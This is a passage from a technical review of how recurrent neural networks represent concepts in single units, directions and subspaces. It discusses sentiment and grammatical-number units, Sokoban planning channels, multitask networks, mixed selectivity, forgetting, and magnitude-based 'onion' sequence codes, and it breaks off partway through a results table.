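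### Sufficient but not necessary

The two studies can both be right because a unit can be sufficient for reading a concept without being necessary. A unit u is sufficient for a concept c if its value alone predicts c well, which means the mutual information I(u; c) is high. It is necessary if the other units cannot make up for its absence. The measure of this is the information lost when u is left out, as in Hintze and Adami's relay formula.

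This loss can be close to zero even if I(u; c) is large. Redundant copies are the simplest case, but many weak units can have the same effect. Suppose one unit indicates the right sentiment 92% of the time, and 101 other units are each right only 57% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the weak units is also right about 92% of the time. An experimenter who examined the units one by one would find one excellent unit and 101 barely better than guessing, but a classifier could replace the excellent unit with the weak ones and do about as well.

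The errors of real units are not independent, so a real group has to be larger or its units more accurate. Even so, this is a plausible explanation for why random sets of 100 units did so well.

Sufficiency and necessity also mean different things for an outside classifier and for the network itself. The evidence on the sentiment unit is:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a classifier rely on this unit alone? | Fit a classifier to it | Yes, with some loss of accuracy |
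| Does a classifier need it? | Fit a classifier to the other units | No |
| Can changing it alter the network's output? | Fix it while the network writes | Yes, though not perfectly |
| Does the network need it? | Knock it out while the network runs | Neither study settles this |

Steering the network also does not show how much a unit contributes to ordinary predictions. Holding the unit at an extreme value for an entire review produces a much stronger signal than usual, so even a unit that normally contributes little could overwhelm the others.

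Sentiment may be easier to locate as a direction. According to *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a single direction in activation space captures most of the information about sentiment in newer language models, and intervening on it affects their behaviour. In Radford and colleagues' LSTM, such a direction might have an unusually large component along one unit and small components along many others. That unit would then be a good detector of sentiment, though a classifier could use the other units in its place. This would fit both sets of results, but nobody has shown that the LSTM stores sentiment this way.

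### Units for singular and plural

Researchers have done the knockout tests for grammatical number that are missing for the sentiment unit. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a two-layer LSTM, with 650 units per layer, that had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "the boy near the cars", and compared the probabilities it assigned to "greets" and "greet". The network passed if it gave the correct form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

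This example is difficult because "cars" is plural and closer to the verb than "boy". To choose the right verb form, the network has to store the subject's number and ignore the other noun's. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and did the same for several other sentence structures.

They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests. Two units had by far the most consistent effect:

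| Example | Intact network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 54.0% | Little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | Little change | 48.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | Little change | 63.7% |
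| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | Little change | 78.3% |

("Little change" means a loss of less than 10%.)

Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Without the relevant unit, accuracy on the harder sentences usually falls to around chance, so the network depends on these units. Nobody has shown the same dependence for the sentiment unit. Averaging over all sentences would have hidden part of this result. On a mixed set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no similar effect.

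When the singular unit receives a singular subject, its input gate opens and the unit stores the number. The input gate then closes, and the forget gate keeps the stored value until the verb. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. Each unit's output weights raise the probability of one verb form relative to the other.

Another unit helps control these gates. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that predicted the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, measured as the number of phrases still incomplete at each word. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rose between the subject and its verb, then dropped sharply. It did this even when another verb came in between. The unit's connections to the two number units were among the strongest in the network, and they pushed the forget gates towards keeping old content and the input gates towards blocking new content.

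Removing all the units that predicted sentence depth significantly reduced accuracy on most of the harder tests. Removing certain single units consistently brought accuracy down to chance, but unit 1150 was not one of them, so other units can presumably take over at least part of its role.

### Number over short distances

If units 988 and 776 store the subject's number, why can the network lose either one and still complete "the boy greets", as the first row of the table shows?

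Lakretz and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity of all the other units when the network read the subject. They then applied this classifier at later words in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. It still gave the right answer for the next few words, but its answers reversed at the second noun. The other units also carry number, but only that of the most recent noun.

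The researchers identified ten such units in the second layer, each with output weights that separated singular from plural verbs. Removing all ten hurt the network's performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. No single unit had a large effect on these sentences, so an experimenter who tested only easy sentences and removed one unit at a time would have found no number units.

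These short-range units may also cause errors. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always encoded the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect that the short-range units outweighed the long-range ones. So although the long-range units are necessary for difficult sentences, predicting the network's verb choices from them alone would overestimate its accuracy.

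Elman's plain network represented the subject's number as a direction across many hidden units. The LSTM's code is more local, perhaps partly because of its gates, though the networks also differ in size and training. Gates favour separate units when a network must keep one piece of information while replacing others. For example, to complete "the boy near the cars greets", it has to remember that "boy" is singular while reading "cars".

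This doesn't establish that either long-range unit is strictly localist. Lakretz and colleagues tested the knockouts on agreement, not on everything else the network learned from Wikipedia. Unit 776 might also carry information unrelated to grammatical number, which these tests would not reveal.

### A plan in the channels of a Sokoban network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned from rewards for solving puzzles, without instructions on how to plan.

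The network's hidden state has 96 channels in three layers. Each channel is a grid of hidden units, one for each square of the board, and uses the same weights at every square. The network therefore has 9,600 hidden units on the 10 by 10 boards used in training, but it is natural to interpret them one channel at a time.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many of them represent future moves. For example, strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right when the box reaches that square. They sorted the channels as follows:

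| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future moves of the player in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

They call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels because together these channels hold the plan. The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Its weights copy activation from one square to the next in the channel's direction. This may be one reason the network keeps directions in separate channels, since a plan to move right has to spread along a row and a plan to move down along a column.

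### Changing the plan

To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations in selected channels and checked whether this made the player take a different action. The success rates over 10,000 moves were:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player channels | 88.1% |
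| Box channels alone | 86.3% |
| Player channels alone | 53.2% |
| Direction from a linear probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Direction from a linear probe for player moves | 20.7% |

The player channels may have scored lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included situations where the player was pushing one. The probes came from earlier work on the same kind of network. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. In this case, at least, intervening on individual channels worked better than intervening along fitted directions.

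They also tested which channels store the plan from one step to the next. They erased only a channel's previous value and let the network recompute its activation, which keeps the network closer to its normal states than an ordinary knockout that holds the channel at zero. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

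This is good evidence that the path channels store the plan, but some of the other 37 channels also matter. They include the next-move channels, which control the player's actions almost perfectly. Erasing their memory does little harm because the network can recompute the next move from the plan. In informal notes, the researchers also describe a non-path channel that responds to boxes, targets and the player's future positions. Removing it changed the results on 18 of 20 puzzles.

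### Channels with more than one meaning

The network spreads its plan for each direction across several channels, with six for pushing boxes down and between three and six for each of the other directions. Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons for this. Information can move only one square with each application of the weights, so channels in several layers allow a plan to spread faster. The network also has separate channels for moves within about 10 steps and for later moves. If two boxes must pass through the same square in different directions, the network can keep the later push in a long-term channel until the first box has moved.

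Many channels also represent more than one thing. The largest group of path channels combines several directions, and some channels with a single label respond to other moves too. One of the long-term channels for pushing boxes down sometimes responds when the player is going to move right. Another channel represents both pushing boxes down and the player's moves up, left and right.

To measure how well the labels fit, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from 17 features, including the positions of objects and future moves in each direction. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations, so the features explained about 44% of the variance. Predictions based only on what was visible on the board had a correlation of 0.21, so the channels clearly contain information about the future. The researchers regard these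 correlations as lower bounds, since a linear formula with yes-or-no features cannot capture gradual changes or plans that the network considered and rejected.

Four more separately trained networks had the same general organisation. An automatic method identified between 28 and 36 channels in each that predicted future moves well, and all of the networks had both short-term and long-term channels. But the method agreed only moderately with the manual labels for the first network, so the exact counts matter less than the presence of the same types of channel.

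### Searching for the best unit

All these studies searched through many units and focused on the ones that matched a concept best. Such a search can find a good match by chance, even if no unit is dedicated to the concept.

Suppose a network has 4,096 units that carry no information about sentiment, and an experimenter tests each one on 100 reviews, half of them positive. A typical unit classifies about 50 correctly, give or take 5. But the experimenter can pick the best unit, and can also choose whether a high value means "positive" or "negative". If the units vary independently, the best one will classify about 69 reviews correctly. On 100 new reviews, the same unit will classify about 50 correctly.

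More data reduces this problem. With 10,000 reviews, the best of the useless units would be right only about 52% of the time, so chance cannot explain the sentiment unit, which correctly classified over 92% of a large set of test reviews. Chance cannot explain the number units either, because with 600 sentences per test, scores vary randomly by only about 1 percentage point. Even the largest of 1,300 such fluctuations would be far smaller than the losses in the table. Lakretz and colleagues also report that their main findings held in networks trained from different starting weights.

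But searching has another effect, which more data cannot remove. Suppose the network represents sentiment along a random direction in the space of its 4,096 units. By chance, some units will have larger components along this direction than others, and the largest squared component will be about 14 times the average. An experimenter who reported only this top unit could make it look special, even though the direction is random and the unit accounts for only 0.35% of the direction's squared length. The sentiment unit is much too accurate on its own to be explained this way, but a unit that is merely the best of thousands might be.

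Experimenters can search through concepts as well as units, and each additional concept is another chance of a match. Karpathy and colleagues looked at their units' activity and then described the patterns they recognised, so a unit that did not fit "inside quotation marks" could still have fitted "inside a comment" or "near the end of a line". Taufeeque and colleagues' automatic method likewise tried several shifts of each channel across the board, and both signs of its activation, before deciding whether the channel matched a direction.

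The best protection against a chance finding is to test the chosen unit in a way that did not influence the choice. Lakretz and colleagues selected unit 1150 partly because its activity was easy to interpret, unlike that of other units that predicted sentence depth. That alone would be weak evidence for its role. They then examined its connections to the number units and found that its weight to one of the input gates was 16 standard deviations from the average. A search through 1,300 units would be very unlikely to produce such a value by chance.

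Reporting the results for every unit also helps. Donnelly and Roegiest tested each of the 4,096 units separately on two of their review datasets and found that a few others classified sentiment about as well as the famous sentiment unit.

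## Units shared between tasks in a network that learns twenty

Nobody can list everything a language model has learned, so Lakretz and colleagues could not test their number units for every other function. In a network trained on a short list of known tasks, an experimenter can test every unit on every task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) point out in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that researchers who study cognition with recurrent networks have usually trained each network on a single task, but in 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained each one on 20. Many hidden units specialised, but mostly in an operation that several tasks require.

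### Twenty tasks and 256 units

Most of the tasks come from experiments on animals. The network receives one or two stimuli, each with a direction on a circle, and has to either answer with a direction or withhold its answer. Stimuli arrive through two separate sets of inputs, called modalities, which stand for something like motion and colour. Another input signals when to wait, and 20 rule inputs indicate the current task.

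| Family | Number of tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond in the direction of the stimulus, either at once, after a signal or after a memory delay |
| Anti | 3 | The same, but in the opposite direction |
| Decision-making | 5 | Choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
| Delayed decision-making | 5 | Choose the stronger of two stimuli that appear one after the other |
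| Matching | 4 | Respond only if two stimuli match, or only if they do not |

The main networks had 256 hidden units with the softplus function, f(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and has no upper limit. Training used gradient descent and mixed the tasks at random.

To find out which units take part in which tasks, Yang and colleagues ran a trained network on many stimuli from one task. They calculated how much each unit's activation varied between stimuli at each moment, and averaged the result over time:

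TVᵢ(A) = average over t of Varⱼ[rᵢ(j, t)]

Here rᵢ(j, t) is the activation of unit i at time t for stimulus j in task A. This "task variance" measures how strongly a unit responds to any differences between stimuli. It misses units that respond only to the rule. A unit that is on throughout every Anti trial and off in all other tasks has a task variance of zero in every task, though the network may need it to distinguish the tasks.

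Each unit has a task variance for each of the 20 tasks. When the researchers grouped units with similar variances, they found about 15 clusters. They then knocked out one cluster at a time and tested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the Anti family, another for decisions based on the first modality, and a third for decisions based on the second. Another cluster was active both when the two stimuli appeared together and when the network had to remember the first until the second arrived.

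Some pairs of tasks share more units than others. Almost no units took part in both the basic Anti task and a simple decision task. The delayed version of that decision task involved all the units from the simple version and needed additional ones.

In the most informative pair of decision tasks, stimuli arrive in both modalities and the network must ignore one of them, a different one in each task. One group of units took part almost exclusively in the first task, a second group almost exclusively in the second, and a third group equally in both. Knocking out the first group made the network fail the first task but left the others intact. Knocking out the second group made it fail the second task, and knocking out the shared group reduced performance on all the decision tasks. The connections explain this pattern, because the rule input for each task suppresses the other task's group, and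 both groups feed into the shared one. The first two groups therefore filter the stimuli, and the shared group makes the decision.

### The activation function and the unit axes

Yang and colleagues also trained 256 networks with different designs. The number of clusters depended more on the activation function than on the architecture, the starting weights or the penalties on weights and activity. Over 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a rectified tanh that turns negative values into 0, had only two, the minimum the method allowed. The results for tanh and rectified tanh come only from gated networks, because no plain network with either function learned all 20 tasks. Yang and colleagues did not explain why the activation functions differed.

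Driscoll and colleagues offer an explanation based on 15 of these tasks. They calculated variance separately for each period of a task, such as the stimulus, the memory delay and the response. In tanh networks, computations formed similar clusters, but these did not line up with single units. They propose that a network uses perpendicular directions for computations that might interfere with one another. If activations cannot be negative and training penalises high activity, those directions tend to align with the units.

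Part of the reason is arithmetic. Two patterns are at right angles if the products of their activations, unit by unit, add up to zero. If no activation is negative, every product must be zero, so the patterns share no active units. Tanh allows negative activations, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both patterns use both units.

A network could keep its activations non-negative and use the rotated code from the first section by adding a constant to each unit, but this would require more activity than the aligned code. The aligned code needs a constant of 1, which gives activations of 0 or 2, and the squared activations of the two units add up to 4 on average. The rotated code needs a constant of √2, which gives activations of 0, √2 or 2√2 and an average total of 6. If activations can be negative, neither code needs a constant, and the average total is 2 for both.

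This cannot be the full explanation, because one of the settings in the 2019 comparison had no penalty on activity, and the penalty made much less difference than the activation function. Rectified tanh is also hard to explain this way. It never goes negative, so it should favour separate units, yet most of the 2019 networks that used it had only two clusters. Driscoll and colleagues, in contrast, report that computations in their non-negative networks used few units each. The two studies used different measures and penalties, so they do not contradict each other outright, but rectified tanh's upper limit on activations may also matter. Tanh also provides a privileged basis, but that was evidently not enough to align the computations with single units.

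### Exclusive-or with a mixed unit

Overlap between variables in a unit can make a computation possible, though so far it has mostly looked like a nuisance, or at best a way to save space. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Rigotti and colleagues (2013) with coining "mixed selectivity" for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode combinations of variables. The term usually refers to nonlinear combinations, where a unit's response to one variable depends on the value of another.

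A task whose answer is the exclusive-or of two variables, a and b, shows why this is useful. Suppose one unit holds a and another holds b, each 0 or 1, and the output is on when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold θ. The output must be off when both variables are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must be on when only one of them is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the output is wrongly on when both are 1, and no choice of weights solves the task.

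Adding a unit m that is on only when both variables are 1 solves it:

| a | b | m | Exclusive-or | a + b − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A unit that mixes the variables linearly, such as 0.5a + 0.7b, would not help, because any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of a and b.

The benefit extends beyond exclusive-or. There are 16 ways to assign a yes or no to the four combinations of a and b. With one unit for each variable, a linear readout with a threshold can produce 14 of them, and adding m allows it to produce all 16. For three variables, separate units allow only 104 of the 256 assignments. Adding four mixed units, one for each pair and one for all three variables, makes all 256 possible. The number of units grows quickly, however, and ten variables would require 1,023 in total.

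The unit m would count as smeared by the 2018 measure, like the unit that detects a block approaching from the left, even though m provides what the other two units lack. Knocking out m would leave recall of a and b intact but make exclusive-or fail in one case out of four. An experimenter who tested only recall of a and b would conclude that m has no function.

The two decision tasks with a modality to ignore also require mixed units. Suppose a and b are now the right answers according to the first and second modality, and c is 1 if the first modality counts and 0 if the second does. If a is 1 and b is 0, changing c from 0 to 1 must turn the output on. If a is 0 and b is 1, the same change must turn it off. In a weighted sum of a, b and c, this change always adds the same amount, so units that each represent only one of the variables are not enough. Yang and colleagues' first filter group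 responds to the first modality only when its rule applies, and the second group does the same for the second modality. The units in these groups are therefore specialised for particular tasks, but they respond to combinations of the variables a, b and c.

### Mixed units in brains and networks

Recordings from animals give mixed support to the idea that brains rely on such units. In the navigation task of *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of the reward was the exclusive-or of a remembered cue and a visible one. Some neurons combined the two cues nonlinearly and, like m, responded to a single type of trial. A fairly small number of these neurons represented the reward direction accurately. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in either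 of the two brain areas it compared.

Mixed units may also appear without being useful for a particular task. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir network, which is a recurrent network whose recurrent connections are random and do not change during training. In 99.9% of its 1,000 units, the response to one task variable depended on another. This test counts any statistically significant effect, however small, but the result suggests that random connections produce mixing by default. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also represent information more reliably, even when no task requires a linear readout of combinations.

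### Computations that several tasks reuse

The clusters in the 20-task network don't show exactly what its tasks share. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues studied fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same as long as the inputs do. A "dynamical motif" is a pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation. One example is a ring of fixed points, where each position on the ring corresponds to a direction on a circle.

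In a task where the network must remember the direction of a stimulus and later respond in that direction, a trained network worked as follows:

1. Before the stimulus, the hidden state settled at a fixed point in the middle of the ring.
2. The stimulus moved the state away from the middle, towards a place that depended on the direction.
3. After the stimulus disappeared, the state moved to the ring and stayed at the place for that direction. The output weights did not pick up the state's position on the ring, so the network did not respond yet.
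4. When the signal to wait ended, the ring turned so that the output weights could read the position, and the network responded.

A network that also learned the Anti version of this task used the same ring for both. In the Anti task, the stimulus sent the state to the opposite side of the ring, so the ring stored the direction of the response in both tasks. If a unit is most active when the state is at the place for 90°, an experimenter who plots its activity against the stimulus will find a preference for 90° in the original task and for 270° in the Anti task. The unit helps hold the direction of the response in both tasks, although it seems inconsistent as a detector of stimulus direction. An experimenter looking for a concept can therefore fail to localise it even though the units specialise, because they specialise in a computation.

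To test whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended their rule inputs in 20 small steps and followed the fixed points from one task to the other. They considered the motif shared if the points moved smoothly and kept their character. In the 15-task networks, several tasks that require memory of a direction shared a ring, and two tasks that require memory of a category shared a pair of stable states. The test can confirm a shared motif but cannot rule one out, because a different way of blending the inputs might have connected the fixed points.

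Knockouts supported this account. In a network with 128 softplus units, removing the cluster for delayed responses reduced performance only on tasks that required them. The fixed points during the stimulus barely changed, but the ring no longer turned far enough for the output weights to read it. Removing the cluster for Anti stimuli hardly changed the fixed points in a task that required the normal response. However, the clusters did not match the motifs perfectly, since Driscoll and colleagues had to remove two neighbouring clusters together to disrupt some of the motifs.

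The tasks still shared motifs in networks almost ten times as large, even without noise, so a shortage of units does not seem to be the reason. Driscoll and colleagues think the tasks share motifs because they combine a small number of operations, and that gradient descent may also encourage sharing. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar division in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions, while the fifth, which required remembering options presented in sequence, used directions nearly at right angles to the rest.

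Changing the rule inputs can also recombine shared operations. Yang and colleagues trained their network with only one rule input active at a time, but it could perform the delayed Anti task when they switched on the inputs for Anti and delayed Go and set the one for Go to −1. In effect, this added the memory delay from delayed Go to the Anti task. The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between its tasks.

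### Does overlap cause forgetting?

Sharing units between tasks may lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new. If two tasks use the same units, training on the second may change what the first depends on. Two preprints from 2026 examined whether overlapping representations cause this forgetting, but neither tested a recurrent network.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish several ways a network can lose a feature. The feature's direction can turn towards those of other features, or its vector can become shorter, which they call fading. The readout can also stop matching the feature, even if the feature is intact. Retraining the readout can repair this, but later layers cannot restore a signal that has become hard to separate from others.

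They measure how much of the space a feature has to itself by its capacity, where φᵢ is the feature's vector:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself. Two features with vectors of length 1, 45° apart, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. If the first vector shrinks to half its length, its feature's capacity falls to about 0.33, although the angle has not changed. If the two vectors were at right angles, the capacity would stay at 1, so shrinking a feature's vector reduces its capacity only when it overlaps with another feature.

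Masip and colleagues first analysed a linear model that reads known features through shared directions. If a new task never activates an old feature, training does not change that feature's vector, even if it overlaps with others. The most harmful case is when the old and new tasks activate the same features but use them differently. An experiment with five successive tasks agreed with this analysis: forgetting was greatest when all features were active in every task but only some were relevant to each. Adding layers made forgetting worse and caused some forgetting even when the tasks used separate features, presumably because features then depend on shared weights in earlier layers.

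Masip and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, on five successive pairs of image classes. The most important features of old tasks faded, while their overlap with other features stayed fairly stable. When they rebuilt the readouts to match the changed feature directions, accuracy recovered clearly only for the first task, so fading was probably the main cause of forgetting. They call this result preliminary because the experiment was small and their method only approximates the network's features. Overlap was higher in a version where the network had to distinguish all the classes with a single readout.

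Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, trained a network on several tasks in sequence, using artificial data generated from known features and repeating some old examples along the way. The network compresses each input into fewer dimensions than a task has features, then assigns it to a class. It carries nothing over from one input to the next. The researchers activated one feature at a time to measure the length of its vector and its overlap with other features, and fitted an equation for how the length changed during training.

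Features that were rarely active overlapped more, as the theory of superposition predicts, but they did not always fade. Features with short vectors and high overlap were most likely to fade, while those with long vectors tended to last even when they overlapped heavily. This fits the calculation above. However, the measure of overlap increases when other features' vectors become longer, even if all the angles stay the same, so the reported rise in superposition during training may partly reflect longer vectors. Wasilewski and colleagues also allowed their equation to include powers up to the tenth, so its exact shape should be treated with some caution.

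Both preprints suggest that overlap makes forgetting more likely under certain conditions, but not that overlap alone is enough to cause forgetting. It is unclear whether the same is true of recurrent networks. These networks apply the same weights at every time step, so a small change to a weight can affect a memory repeatedly, much as depth made forgetting worse in the linear model.

The best evidence from recurrent networks comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained some of their networks on tasks in sequence. Ordinary training caused substantial forgetting, which they reduced by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With this penalty, a network could still do well on a memory task after learning five others. The protected networks also shared more units between tasks. In the two decision tasks that required ignoring one modality, most units took part about equally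 in both, whereas unprotected networks had the three groups described earlier. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys during similar tasks looked more like those from the protected networks. These results show that a network can share many units and still forget little, but not that sharing protects memories, because the penalty probably caused both the sharing and the better memory.

Driscoll and colleagues avoided forgetting altogether by leaving the recurrent weights unchanged. They trained networks on some of the tasks, then added one more and adjusted only the weights from the new task's rule input. A network that had learned one task with an Anti response and another with a memory delay learned to combine the two about as quickly as a network that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks with no earlier practice on an Anti task learned more slowly and less reliably. The method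 also worked less well for two of the matching tasks, which require a computation that no other task uses.

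## Variables without a direction of their own in sequence-copying networks

When concepts share hidden units, researchers usually look for directions instead of single units. Elman did this for grammatical number, and it works perfectly in the rotated code from the first section. A variable with many values, such as which of 30 symbols came third in a sequence, may need a subspace, which is a set of directions taken together. Both methods rely on the assumption that the variable has a direction or subspace of its own. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this assumption. The weak version is that networks represent some features as linear directions, and the strong version is that they represent all features this way. Networks that copy sequences support the weak version but are a counterexample to the strong one.

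### A basis derived from the weights

Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained plain tanh networks on tasks with two phases. In the first phase, the network receives s vectors, one per step, each consisting of d numbers that are +1 or −1. In the second, it receives only zeros, and at each step it must output a new vector by applying a fixed linear rule to the last s vectors. In the simplest task, the rule is to output the vector from s steps ago, so the network keeps repeating the sequence.

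They worked out a circuit that could do this in a linear network. It divides the hidden state into s subspaces, called variable memories, each with up to d dimensions. At every step, the recurrent weights copy the content of each memory into the one before it. The last memory receives the result of the rule, and the output weights read only this memory. The vectors therefore move through the subspaces, much as some memories described in earlier sections moved between units.

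The memories need not line up with the units, but the weights contain enough information to find them. The output weights identify the last memory, because that is the one they read. Whatever is in it moves to the previous memory at the next step, so multiplying its directions by the recurrent matrix gives the directions of the previous memory. Repeating this finds the rest:

Ψₛ = Wᵣ* and Ψₖ = Wₕˢ⁻ᵏWᵣ*

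The columns of Ψₖ are the directions of memory k, and Wᵣ* contains the directions that correspond to the output weights Wᵣ. The algorithm also removes directions in which activity dies out by itself and uses principal component analysis to describe the rest of the space.

In a small example of the rotated code, two units hold h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2, and the network has to output a, b, a, b and so on. The output weights compute (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is a. At each step, the recurrent weights leave h₁ unchanged and reverse the sign of h₂, so the same output weights then give b. Someone watching the units would see one stay constant and the other keep switching sign. The algorithm starts from the output direction, (1, 1)/√2, and multiplies it by the recurrent matrix to get (1, −1)/√2. The values along these two directions are a and b, which swap places at every step.

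Karuvally and colleagues applied the method to networks with 128 units that had to repeat eight vectors of eight numbers. The hidden states showed no meaningful pattern when examined unit by unit. In the new coordinates, each input vector was visible in its own memory and moved to the next memory at every step. The recurrent matrix also became readable, with one block of weights copying each memory to the next and another computing the rule.

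Karuvally and colleagues call the result a privileged basis, although it comes from the trained weights rather than the architecture. They also describe the original hidden state as a superposition of the memories. The eight memories have 64 dimensions in total, which fit into 128 units without overlapping, so this is not superposition in the strict sense.

To test whether networks generally learn this circuit, the researchers compared eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches and rotates space and do not depend on the choice of axes. They used four tasks, two network sizes and three strengths of penalty on the weights. With the strongest penalty, accuracy stayed at chance. In 12 of the other 16 combinations, the angles of the eigenvalues matched the theory with an average error of about 0.01 or less. Part of this agreement follows from the task, because a linear network that repeats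 every possible sequence of eight vectors must have eigenvalues at these angles. It is more informative that the trained tanh networks behaved so much like linear ones, since the method requires this.

Three of the four combinations that did not match had average accuracies of 85% to 93%. The fourth, the repetition task with 64 units, averaged 97% and had exactly as many units as the circuit needs. Another network had to remember 16 five-bit vectors, or 80 bits, but the linear analysis found only 63 directions in which activity would last. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that this network had learned a nonlinear code, and its hidden states remained hard to interpret even in the derived coordinates. They also warn that small numerical errors in computing the basis can make it unreadable even when the circuit is present.

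### Three symbols at three scales

A network can also store several symbols along the same directions and distinguish their positions by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found this kind of code in small GRUs. They call it an onion representation because the network has to remove one layer to reach the next.

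Two hidden units are enough for a simple version. Suppose there are four symbols with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). The network stores the first symbol of a sequence at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01:

h = e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.01e₃

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the directions of the three symbols. The sequence A, D, D gives the state (1, −0.11). All 64 possible sequences have different states, and one can decode them by starting with the largest scale:

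| Step | State | Closest direction | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.11) | A | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −0.11) | D | (0, −0.1) |
| 3 | (0, −0.01) | D | (0, −0.01) |

No linear projection can isolate the second symbol. Projecting onto a vector v gives v·e₁ + 0.1 v·e₂ + 0.01 v·e₃. For the result not to depend on the first symbol, v·e₁ must be the same for all four symbols. A and C are opposites, so the first coordinate of v must be 0, and the same argument for B and D makes the second coordinate 0. The projection is then 0 for every sequence. With any other v, a symbol in first place contributes ten times as much to the projection as the same symbol in second place.

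Adding a threshold does not help. If we leave out the third symbol, the states (1.1, 0) and (−0.9, 0) both have A in second place, while (0.9, 0), which lies between them, has C. No straight line can separate the two states with A from the one with C.

Knocking out single units gives contradictory results. In the sequence A, D, D, setting the second unit to zero leaves (1, 0), which preserves the first symbol and erases the other two. In D, A, A, the state is (0.11, −1), and the same knockout leaves (0.11, 0). The decoder above would then output A, C, C, because it gets the first symbol wrong, subtracts the wrong vector and so gets the later symbols wrong too. The second unit therefore seems to hold the later symbols in one sequence and the first symbol in the other.

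### Three ways to repeat a sequence

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. While repeating them, the network received each symbol it output as its next input. They trained five networks of each size and tested three possible codes for the sequence by changing the hidden state at the end of the input.

The researchers first tested whether each position had its own subspace. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position. They then replaced the components for some positions with those from another sequence's hidden state and checked whether the network output the correct mixture of the two sequences.

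The second was a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Pairs are useful because the network can find the symbol it has just output in the stored pairs and output its partner next.

For the magnitude code, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, they added the difference between the new and old vectors, multiplied by that position's scale. In the two-unit example, changing the second symbol from D to B means adding 0.1(B − D), or (0, 0.2).

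The next table gives the success rates, along with the accuracy of a linear probe that tried to read the whole sequence from the hidden state:

| Hidden units | Intact network | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
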